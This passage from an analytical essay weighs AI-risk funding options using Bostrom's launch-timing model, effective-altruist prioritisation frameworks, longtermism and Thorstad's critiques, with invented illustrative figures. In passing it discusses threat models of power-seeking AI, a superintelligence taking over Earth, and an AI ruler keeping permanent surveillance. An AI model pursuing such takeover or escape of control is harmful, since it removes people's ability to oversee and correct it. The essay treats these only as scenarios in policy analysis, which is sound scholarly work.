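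Doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the delay again. The last row takes into account that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it. This makes waiting slightly more attractive. With a starting risk of 50%, the decision-maker in that row waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

In the model, people alive now could also gain from better safety research. With a starting risk of 50% and every year counting equally, life expectancy is about 910 years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk annually, and about 1,230 years if it removes 50%. So someone could accept the whole model and still want to fund option A. Part of the gain comes from launching sooner, which can be a problem if the people who launch care mainly about themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021)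 found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might tempt such actors to launch earlier, so spreading those techniques would not always lower existential risk.

In later versions, Bostrom separates the stage before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario, the system arrives after five years, and the best pause is then about 9 months if the initial risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the decision-maker can also speed up the first stage, the best launch date in both cases is 3.7 years earlier than it would be with no speeding up or pausing.

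Under this model, the value of option E depends on when the slowdown happens. A campaign that delays development today could cost lives, but one that makes a short pause possible at the end of development could save many.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and AI systems that might be moral patients. He also points out that nobody controls the launch date. An attempted pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Hardware could keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden afterwards, and a temporary ban could become permanent. For these reasons, he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the comments under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks it may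 be one part of a more plausible view and wants to know what that part implies.

The model has only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long life for everyone. A launch could also leave most people alive but ruled by whoever controls the AI, or extend only the lives of the rich. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall from 97% to 77%. A launch that left most people worse off than they are now would lower the acceptable risk further.

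Other ways of extending life also support waiting longer, because fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to benefit. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. An adviser who thinks ordinary medical research has a good chance of producing one should favour a longer delay than the table shows.

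### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom considers only people alive today, given his earlier work on the far future. The change is smaller than it appears, because Bostrom had already written in his 2003 paper that considering only people alive today should lead to an emphasis on speed. Häggström's more important complaint is that the calculation leaves out how people alive today care about what happens after they die.

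Bostrom expects people's concern for one another to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an early launch for their parents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people who already exist.

Even a modest concern for later generations would make a large difference to the launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of what remains each year. Launching after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%, gives people alive now the longest life expectancy. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, then by the paper's formula they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

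Häggström also objects that Bostrom puts people's well-being in place of their preferences. He thinks ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the model could say that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström regards acting on that as unacceptable paternalism. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

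Bostrom responded to a similar criticism in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks and benefits. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle whether a developer may launch superintelligence when most people would refuse. A utilitarian who holds that only welfare matters has no direct reason to let those people decide.

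Another commenter on the online version argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality. The simple model doesn't quite imply this, since a gamble for a 1,400-year life is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 3%. But the required chance shrinks as the lifespan grows. For a life of 140,000 years it would be about 0.03%, so the model implies that a generation that believed such a life was possible should have taken almost any risk to get it.

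Another objection concerns footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The model therefore gives the same value to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as to one that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because the second leaves about 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

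Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. This is true, but the later models include launches with a risk of about 20%, and the objection works at that level too. He also says that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the second launch would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both are good reasons to treat the two launches differently, but a strict utilitarian can't use either directly, because they depend on something other than total welfare.

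### Objections to adding up welfare

The footnote objection is one case of a general worry about utilitarianism, that a large enough benefit to some people can justify almost anything done to others. Adding up welfare can also let many small harms outweigh a grave harm to one person. In the invented figures, a death is a loss of 40 QALYs and a wrongly denied loan or job is a loss of 0.25, so preventing 161 wrongful denials counts for more than saving one life. Someone who finds this wrong may want to compare what is at stake for each individual before adding anything up.

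That can change the ranking of A to D, but only if the adviser compares each person's expected gain in advance. D then comes first, because the people it helps each expect to gain three months, while everyone else expects to gain a minute or two. If the adviser instead compares what people would actually lose if the harm occurred, the victims in options A and B lose 40 years each, and those in D still come last. The first approach is open to the objection that Greaves and MacAskill make with their examples of the soldier and the voter, because it gives almost no weight to any action that slightly helps each of a very large number of people.

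Utilitarians are also indifferent to how welfare is distributed. Prioritarians add up benefits too, but give extra weight to those for people who are worse off. If the people helped by option D are worse off than average, a prioritarian would count their gains for more. D would move up one place only if those gains counted more than 3.2 times as much as the gains from C, and would come first only if they counted more than 8 times as much as the gains from B.

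Priority to the worse off does not clearly favour D, though. Someone who dies at 30 in a pandemic has had a shorter life than someone who is refused a loan at 60, and is worse off on that measure. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should generally favour an earlier launch of superintelligence, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers one exception, the view that a life is complete at about 70 and gains little from further years. On that view, the best launch date is much later, because the young have most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks illness and isolation are the main reasons old age now seems less worth having, and a successful launch might remove them.

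The most familiar objection to utilitarianism is that it permits people to violate rights whenever doing so increases total welfare. If a campaign against AI-enabled tyranny could do more good by lying to the public or breaking into a government's computers, a utilitarian who judges each act by its results would have to approve. Many people therefore accept side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to others even for a better outcome. None of the options A to D requires violating rights, so constraints would affect how the foundation's grantees may work but not the ranking. They matter much more to the decision to launch superintelligence, which would expose people to a risk of death without their consent.

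Indirect utilitarians try to respect rights without giving up on welfare. They choose rules, habits and institutions by their effects on welfare, then follow them even when breaking a rule seems likely to do more good in a particular case. People are bad at predicting results and easily find excuses, so a firm rule against lying may produce more welfare than deciding case by case.

This could affect the ranking as well as the means. A foundation that always funds the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick options whose estimates are too high, and the error can be very large for something as uncertain as extinction risk. An indirect utilitarian might therefore adopt a rule of shrinking poorly supported estimates before comparing them. If the foundation had good evidence for D's figure of 5,000 and divided the figures for A, B and C by ten, they would fall to 3,200, 4,000 and 1,600,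 and D would come first. The right amount of shrinking depends on how reliable such estimates have been, and for extinction risk there is no past record to check.

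## Ranking by the effect of the next dollar or worker

The ranking by total welfare took the effect of each $10 million grant as given. Effective altruists also ask how that effect depends on how much others already spend. Once other funders have paid for the best projects on a problem, the next grant has to go to a weaker one, however serious the problem is.

In 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell generally considered only grants that it expected to be at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the average across all its grants was about 16 times. A donor who went by the average would expect an extra dollar to do twice as much good as it would in a programme just above the threshold.

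### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually split the effect of an extra dollar into three factors. The most precise version is in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. It builds on earlier work at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and is now the foundation Coefficient Giving.

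Importance is the good that people would do by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share they would solve by increasing resources by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

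"Share solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. The equation is therefore true by definition, and it helps only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

Option B, safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks, is an example. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people is 1%, and funders already spend $200 million on preventing it. At 40 QALYs per death, the expected loss is 40 million QALYs.

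| Factor | Invented figure for option B |
|---|---|
| Importance | 400,000 QALYs for each 1% of the problem solved |
| Tractability | 0.02% of the problem solved for each 1% increase in spending |
| Neglectedness | A 5% increase in spending from $10 million |

Multiplying 400,000 by 0.02 and then by 5 gives 40,000 QALYs, the figure in the original table.

### When other funders spend more

80,000 Hours thinks that returns on most problems probably diminish logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. If so, each doubling of spending would solve about the same amount of the problem. Increasing spending from $200 million to $400 million would achieve about as much as increasing it from $400 million to $800 million, and the effect of one more dollar would be inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

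If other funders triple their spending on B to $600 million, the foundation's $10 million increases the total by only 1.67%, and the same multiplication gives about 13,300 QALYs.

| Option | QALYs from $10 million | After others treble spending on B |
|---|---|---|
| A. Research against loss of control | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| B. Safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| C. Work against the use of AI to seize power | 16,000 | 16,000 |
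| D. Audits and legal aid | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The order is now A, C, B, D. A pandemic would be just as deadly, but the foundation's money would do less to prevent it. Under this assumption, B loses first place once other funders increase their spending by more than a quarter. It falls behind C when they spend 2.5 times as much, and behind D when they spend 8 times as much.

The adviser therefore needs to know what other funders plan to spend as well as what they spend today. If several foundations read the same table and all chose B, each would achieve less than it expected. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who work together should spread across several problems and consider where each person has an advantage over the others.

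### Comparison with the best health charities

The foundation has set its money aside for AI risk work, but a cause-neutral adviser would ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. On the invented figures, A prevents 800 expected deaths for $10 million, or one for every $12,500. B prevents one expected death for every $10,000 before the new spending and one for every $30,000 afterwards.

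GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives much lower costs for the four programmes it recommends most highly, averaged across grants that GiveWell directed to them between 2022 and 2024.

| Programme | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 |
| Bednets | $5,500 |

At these costs, $10 million would save about 1,800 to 2,900 lives, more than twice as many as A. Most of the people saved would be young children, who would usually have more than 40 years ahead of them, so the gap in QALYs would be even wider.

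These figures are averages, so the next $10 million may achieve less than they imply. If an extra dollar achieved half as much as the average dollar, saving a life would cost between $7,000 and $11,000. B, at $10,000, would then be competitive, but A would still cost more.

AI risk work therefore doesn't automatically rank first when only people alive now count. To match the health charities' average figures, A would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by between 2.3 and 3.6 in 10 million, instead of 1 in 10 million. Some effective altruists think AI risk work is at least that effective. 80,000 Hours holds that AI and biological risks would plausibly remain the top problems for someone who ignored future generations and animals, provided that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) would be transformative and could arrive by 2030. Someone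 who also rejected those assumptions about AGI might put global health first.

### Personal fit and replaceability

People choosing a job can use the same three factors, but they also have to consider how well the work suits them. 80,000 Hours calls this personal fit, and thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Fit matters less for someone who takes a well-paid job in order to donate, since the charity gets the same dollar whoever earned it.

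A difference of that size could easily change the adviser's ranking. Suppose a year of ordinary work on A does 6.4 times as much good as a year on D, the same ratio as for money. A lawyer who would be ten times as effective in legal aid as in technical research should then choose D.

She might also find legal or policy work within option A or C. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* argues that people often overlook such roles because they think of AI safety as technical research. Organisations in the field also need people who can manage operations, explain the subject to the public or work with government.

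A worker's marginal impact also depends on replaceability, which is how much of the work someone else would have done anyway. If a researcher would do 100 units of useful work a year at a safety laboratory, and the next-best applicant would do 90, she adds only 10 by taking the job. If she would do 40 units at a legal aid group that would otherwise leave the post empty, she seems to do more good there.

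But the applicant she displaces may also do good in another job. If he would do 35 units of good there, her decision to join the laboratory adds 45 in total, making the laboratory the slightly better choice. In practice, nobody knows these numbers, but a candidate can at least ask an employer how hard the post has been to fill.

Late in 2026, suitable workers may have been scarcer than money. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, reports that many AI safety organisations can't find the right people and that substantial funding is available for good projects. She also warns applicants that they may hear nothing back. Organisations can be short of staff and still turn people away if many apply but few meet the standard. In that case, a strong candidate adds a great deal, while an average one adds very little.

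### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

80,000 Hours has published the best-known ranking based on this method. The organisation's main concern about AI used to be systems with goals that conflict with human interests. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added more AI-related problems and merged the list's separate categories into a single ranking.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduces the top of the list, which has power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. These correspond roughly to options A, C and B, the order the adviser reached after the new spending on B. The match is partly a coincidence, since 80,000 Hours gives much more weight to future generations than the table does. The moral status of digital minds, the subject of option F, is in a group of emerging challenges just below the top problems. Discrimination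 by automated systems has no entry of its own on the main list.

80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in some ways. It also stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI after changing its strategy in April 2025, so its views on global health and factory farming rest mainly on older research. The list is more useful for choosing which AI risk to work on than for deciding whether to work on AI at all.

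80,000 Hours' career advice has become much more insistent. When it announced its change of strategy in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*, it still did not think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. On 30 November 2026, Rodriguez, who hosts its podcast, asked people working on other important problems to move to AI safety, make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

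Her argument depends on how soon AI companies could develop systems that nobody can control. She thinks this could happen within 12 to 18 months, so 2027 might be the last year in which most people can make a difference. She repeats a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. If someone has a year and needs three months to change jobs, nine useful months remain, and a month's delay wastes more than 10% of them. With ten years left, the same delay would waste less than 1%.

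The advice is therefore only as good as the forecast. Rodriguez addresses people who already think that superintelligence may be a year or two away, and the same reasoning gives someone who expects decades of slower progress little reason to hurry. She also says her readers can return to their old work if humanity gets through the danger, but the people whom that work would have helped in the meantime may suffer a permanent loss, such as the death of a child.

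### How Coefficient Giving chooses AI grants

Coefficient Giving relies on very different kinds of evidence for health and for AI. It uses GiveWell's estimates for much of its health funding. Its $175 million allocation for 2026 adds to more than $1 billion of earlier commitments, which it believes have saved over 100,000 lives (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

No one can count lives saved by AI grants in this way. Zabel, who leads the foundation's work on projects that would help if little time is left, looks for work that can have an effect soon. Rodriguez reports that Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can pay off quickly. In terms of the formula, she is judging tractability by what can be done before a deadline. A ten-year research programme could score well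 on importance and neglectedness and still be a poor choice if the critical decisions come in two years.

The foundation is also willing to make very large grants to new organisations. According to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI safety group Resolution raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving within a few months of starting. That is almost as much as the foundation committed to GiveWell's recommendations for the whole of 2026. The foundation can fund both on this scale partly because it practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among ethical outlooks instead of giving it all to one.

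The Resolution grant also does not fit the usual assumption of diminishing returns. Resolution argues that its research needs a big organisation with a lot of computing power. If that is right, the first $10 million might achieve little by itself and the last $10 million a great deal. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase within an organisation, but thinks they usually diminish across a whole problem.

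### Whether neglect is a good sign

*against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with very little justification. One reason for doubt is that people may neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes try to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think doing so would be very hard.

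Tractability should account for this, but an adviser can easily count neglect as an advantage and forget to lower the tractability estimate. An adviser can also overlook indirect effort, meaning work done for another purpose that also helps with the problem. If the adviser leaves out what AI companies do to secure their own systems, for example, option A will look more neglected than it is.

The proportional increase from one more worker also depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000, while its problem list puts the number working on reducing AI risks in general at fewer than 10,000. One more worker would be an increase of about 0.1% on the first count and could be little more than 0.01% on the second.

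A problem can also quickly become less neglected. The problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated, before the field's recent growth, that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. If the field has since grown to 1,000, logarithmic returns imply that one more person now achieves about 30% as much as before, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable. Many effective altruists think it has become both.

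Defenders of neglectedness reply that neglect is a good sign when people ignore a problem for bad reasons. Future generations can't vote or buy anything, so governments and businesses have little reason to serve them. Someone who cares about them much more than most people do should expect to find good opportunities that others have left. This reply is weaker when a problem affects people alive now, who have votes and money. If governments spend little on preventing a disaster that could kill their own citizens, an adviser should find out why before treating the low spending as an opportunity.

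### Estimates too uncertain to rank the options

All three factors are hard to estimate for AI, and the errors multiply. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, though about 7 is more typical if the errors are independent. The best of the adviser's four options is only 8 times as good as the worst, so errors of this size could change the ranking.

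80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and its own rule of thumb treats a difference of three points or less as closer to a tie. The gap between B and D in the original table is 1.8 points, so by that standard, too, the whole ranking of A to D is a close call.

People who make these decisions rarely do the full calculation. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that very few effective altruists try to solve the equation. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) says that he put in far more than the required hours when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work. He still could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

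The usual defence is that some differences are large enough to show up even in bad data. 80,000 Hours' founders were impressed by a comparison of health treatments in which the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The analysis contained errors that exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments still ranked highest after the errors were corrected. 80,000 Hours also points out that people who refuse to compare problems still end up favouring some of them, but with less thought.

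Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the method can rank A to D. The health comparison used results from randomised trials, and no such trials exist for preventing an AI catastrophe. The formula can still help the adviser find which missing number matters most. In the invented case, a reliable figure for other funders' plans on B would help more than a slightly better estimate of D.

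### Measurement, institutions and injustice

Critics have long accused effective altruists of preferring work whose effects they can measure. A bednet programme has been tested in trials, whereas a campaign to change a law may succeed once for reasons nobody can repeat. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Mounk, MacAskill replies that people can do even more good by working on things that are not easy to measure.

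Much of the movement's spending supports his view. GiveWell (2026) reports that 71% of the funds it directed in 2025 went to programmes other than those of its top charities, and it now also pays for advice to governments. 80,000 Hours cites a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years persuading hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The effects of AI risk grants are even harder to measure, and the more serious worry there is that funders trust weak estimates too much.

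A deeper criticism concerns the causes of harm. In a 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected that effective altruists take existing institutions largely for granted. Crary develops this argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She holds that effective altruists use welfare measures from economics to assess single kinds of action, such as a medical treatment, and so neglect the social structures that produce misery. She argues that they help the suffering continue by drawing money away from movements that challenge those structures.

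Some effective altruists reply that their principles allow them to support social movements and use evidence from sociology and political theory. Crary thinks this reply fails because their method requires a detached point of view for comparing welfare across all places and species. She thinks nobody can understand racism or the dispossession of Indigenous peoples from that point of view, because understanding them requires knowing how particular institutions came about and whom they serve. She adds that such institutions work partly by hiding the suffering they cause.

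Option D shows that each side is partly right. The table counts 20,000 wrongful decisions as separate losses, as if the only remedy were helping one person at a time. Someone who knew the history of a lending system might see that a single court case could change how every lender uses it. If the case had a 5% chance of sparing 2 million people a loss of 0.25 QALY each, its expected benefit would be 25,000 QALYs, five times the table's figure for D. Once the new spending on B is counted, D would then rank second.

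An effective altruist can accept this correction without changing the method, if someone supplies the knowledge. Crary's argument is a good reason to consult historians, campaigners and the people affected before filling in the table, but it doesn't show that their knowledge can never inform an estimate. The charge of ignoring institutions is also weaker for AI risk work than for bednets, since C and E are attempts to change who holds power and what companies may do.

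Crary's complaint that effective altruists work within existing economic arrangements is harder to answer. Zabel's first recommendation is to influence AI companies, from inside or as an outside advocate, and effective altruists' ties to those companies may make some alternatives harder to see. A marginal comparison also tends to favour reforms that one grant could bring about over changes that need a large movement, because one donor's contribution to a movement's success is hard to estimate.

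Part of her objection would hold even if the estimates were perfect. People who protest against injustice often want the institutions responsible to make amends, and don't see an equal gain in welfare for someone else as a substitute. The formula leaves out that claim unless the adviser counts repair as good in itself.

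## Deciding how much weight the far future gets

An adviser who can estimate the effect of the next dollar still has to decide how far into the future to count effects. Adding one future generation to the invented figures moved option C (work against the use of AI to seize power) from third place to first, and moved option A (research against loss of control) ahead of option B (safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks). Longtermists want to count every generation that might follow. That makes the numbers for A and C so large that the other options hardly matter, and much of the debate about longtermism is about whether to believe those numbers.

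### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as their benchmark for how much good money can do in roughly the next 100 years, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then try to show that money can be expected to do far more good after that period.

Their first premise is that the future is very large in expectation. If humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a mammal species, and each century contains 10 billion lives, 100 trillion people are still to come. That is their most cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10^24 people, because humans might settle other planets and some future people might be conscious AI systems. Even a small chance of a huge population can greatly raise the expected number of people. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100, while a 50% chance that humanity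 dies out soon only halves it.

The second premise is that people alive now can make a predictable difference to that future. The expected effects of most actions fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", which would probably last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world ruled by a superintelligent AI system, which could copy itself indefinitely and would not age. Changing the odds of entering such a state has an effect that doesn't fade.

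The third premise is that changing those odds is cheap enough. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill multiply two guesses. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and they think $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The table compares the result with their estimates for pandemics and asteroids.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
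|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on the most cautious estimate of the future's size, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill name these cost estimates as one of the weakest points in their argument.

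Greaves and MacAskill's last premise is that a life is equally important whenever someone lives it, and they say the argument would fail without something close to this. At a discount rate of 1% a year, saving a life 1,000 years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as saving one today. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but many economists use it.

### Which other views can accept the argument

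Greaves and MacAskill offer the argument from high stakes to people who believe in moral prohibitions, but non-utilitarians can also become longtermists for other reasons. Prioritarians and people who dislike risk can accept longtermism because most of the work it proposes is meant to prevent catastrophes.

People who hold person-affecting views usually deny that extinction is bad for those who never exist. But many of these views can still count it as bad that people live badly under a permanent tyranny, which could have a large population. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think work on AI has wider appeal than work on asteroids. It may even appeal to someone who sees no point in prolonging the future because they expect it to contain more suffering than happiness. The narrow view, on which only people alive now count, rules out these far-future reasons for working on AI.

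Critics also worry that such high stakes could justify atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the most serious prohibitions may be absolute or nearly so, and that people can almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without breaking them. For example, they think France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

### The adviser's figures with 100 trillion future people

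Option A lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that is worth 10 million expected lives. Option B prevents 1,000 expected deaths, but humanity would survive the pandemic without it. Option C would be worth the equivalent of 25 million lives if the tyranny lasted as long as humanity, because the tyranny would then halve the value of the same future.

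If each future person lives 80 years in full health, A is worth 800 million life-years, 20,000 times B's 40,000. Even if the estimate for A were 1,000 times too high, A would still be worth 20 times as much as B, so the adviser barely needs to check the facts.

### What happens if the danger never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that numbers like this depend on what happens after the danger passes. He uses a simple model by another philosopher, Toby Ord, in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

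*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* ÷ *r*

Suppose a grant removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*, so the grant is worth

(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of a grant does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, the grant removes more danger, but there is also less future to save, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Even a grant that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one more century's worth of value.

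For the adviser's case, let *r* be 10%. With 8 billion people alive throughout the century, *v* is 800 billion life-years. Option A cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million, which is one millionth of the 10% risk, so A is worth 800,000 life-years. That is still 20 times as much as B, but a thousandth of the earlier figure.

A still ranks above B, but now by less than the 27-fold error that estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness could together produce.

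The result depends on how high the risk of extinction is. If humanity faced a 1% risk each century and A still lowered this century's risk by 1 in 10 million, A would be worth 8 million life-years. At a risk of 0.01%, A would be worth 800 million, the same as if there were 100 trillion future people. So assuming 100 trillion future people amounts to assuming a risk of about 0.01% per century. Many longtermists think the risk is more than 10% this century. Thorstad points out that this pessimism weakens their case, unless they can explain why the risk will fall.

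The model also gives every century equal value. At a 10% risk, A would be worth 8 million life-years if each century's value grew in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 152 million if it grew with the square of that number. Such growth can restore much of the original figure, but it would require a much larger population or much better lives.

### Three corrections to the calculation

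*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often leave out important facts.

One mistake is to assume that a small change in humanity's total chance of survival is easy to bring about. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives if humanity could last a billion years. But to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 2 in a million in every century. In the adviser's case, a 1 in 10 million chance of lasting 10,000 centuries requires a risk below about 0.16% per century.

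The foundation can affect the risk this century but has little control over the risk in the other 9,999 centuries. Later generations would have to keep paying for safety mostly to benefit people who come after them, and nobody alive now could make them do it.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a grant doesn't address. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what society would gain from spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1%. In one of their three models, saving a life-year costs between $18 and $50. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. The same problem affects option A, since people who survive the arrival of advanced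 AI can still die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

The last mistake is to assume that humanity will fill all the space available to it. The global fertility rate has fallen from more than 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the level that keeps a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. In that case, A saves 2,000 to 3,000 expected future lives, or 160,000 to 240,000 life-years. That is four to six times as many life-years as B saves, even if nothing else ever threatens humanity.

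Nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years, so this projection is better as a warning than as an estimate. It would also be little help to the adviser in judging a future of conscious AI systems. Such systems could be much more likely than humans to fill the available space if their designers made them value expansion. Thorstad notes that anyone who counts these AI populations in full may have to put the AI systems' safety ahead of the well-being of future humans.

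### Whether the danger will pass

The main longtermist reply is that extinction risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has developed dangerous technology before learning to manage it, and will be fairly safe once it learns to.

The table shows option A's value in life-years, calculated with Thorstad's formula, assuming a risk of 10% per century during the dangerous period. If the risk never fell, A would be worth 800,000 life-years.

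| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 7.3 million | 72 million | 720 million |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 million | 31 million | 310 million |
| 50 centuries | 0.8 million | 1.3 million | 5.4 million |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

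Thorstad considers three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds all of them inconclusive. One is that humanity will become wiser. He replies that familiar improvements are too small. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so if either country started to protect everyone on Earth instead of only its own citizens, it would be protecting less than seven times as many people. The United States would be protecting about 25 times as many.

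Leopold Aschenbrenner has given an economic reason why the risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society should spend more on safety. In his model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most pessimists come from new technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it.

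The third reason is that humans may settle other planets, so one disaster could not kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth reason, the one most relevant to option A. Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under a single authority that could manage every other risk. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an AI ruler could monitor all of society and stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts. It is easier to see how such a system could keep the risk low for thousands of centuries than how wiser voters could.

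However, AI could also increase the risk. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, warns that rapid progress might lead to new weapons of mass destruction. The monitoring that would make extinction unlikely would also make the tyranny in option C permanent. So advanced AI makes a long, safe future more plausible, but doesn't ensure that it would be a good one.

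A less ambitious version of the reply is that building superintelligence for the first time may be a danger humanity faces only once. If it accounts for 9 of the 10 percentage points of risk this century, and the other point remains in every later century, then A is worth about 8 million life-years by Thorstad's formula, ten times as much as when the risk never falls. This version requires only that the first such system doesn't leave behind a series of new dangers, not that humanity becomes much wiser.

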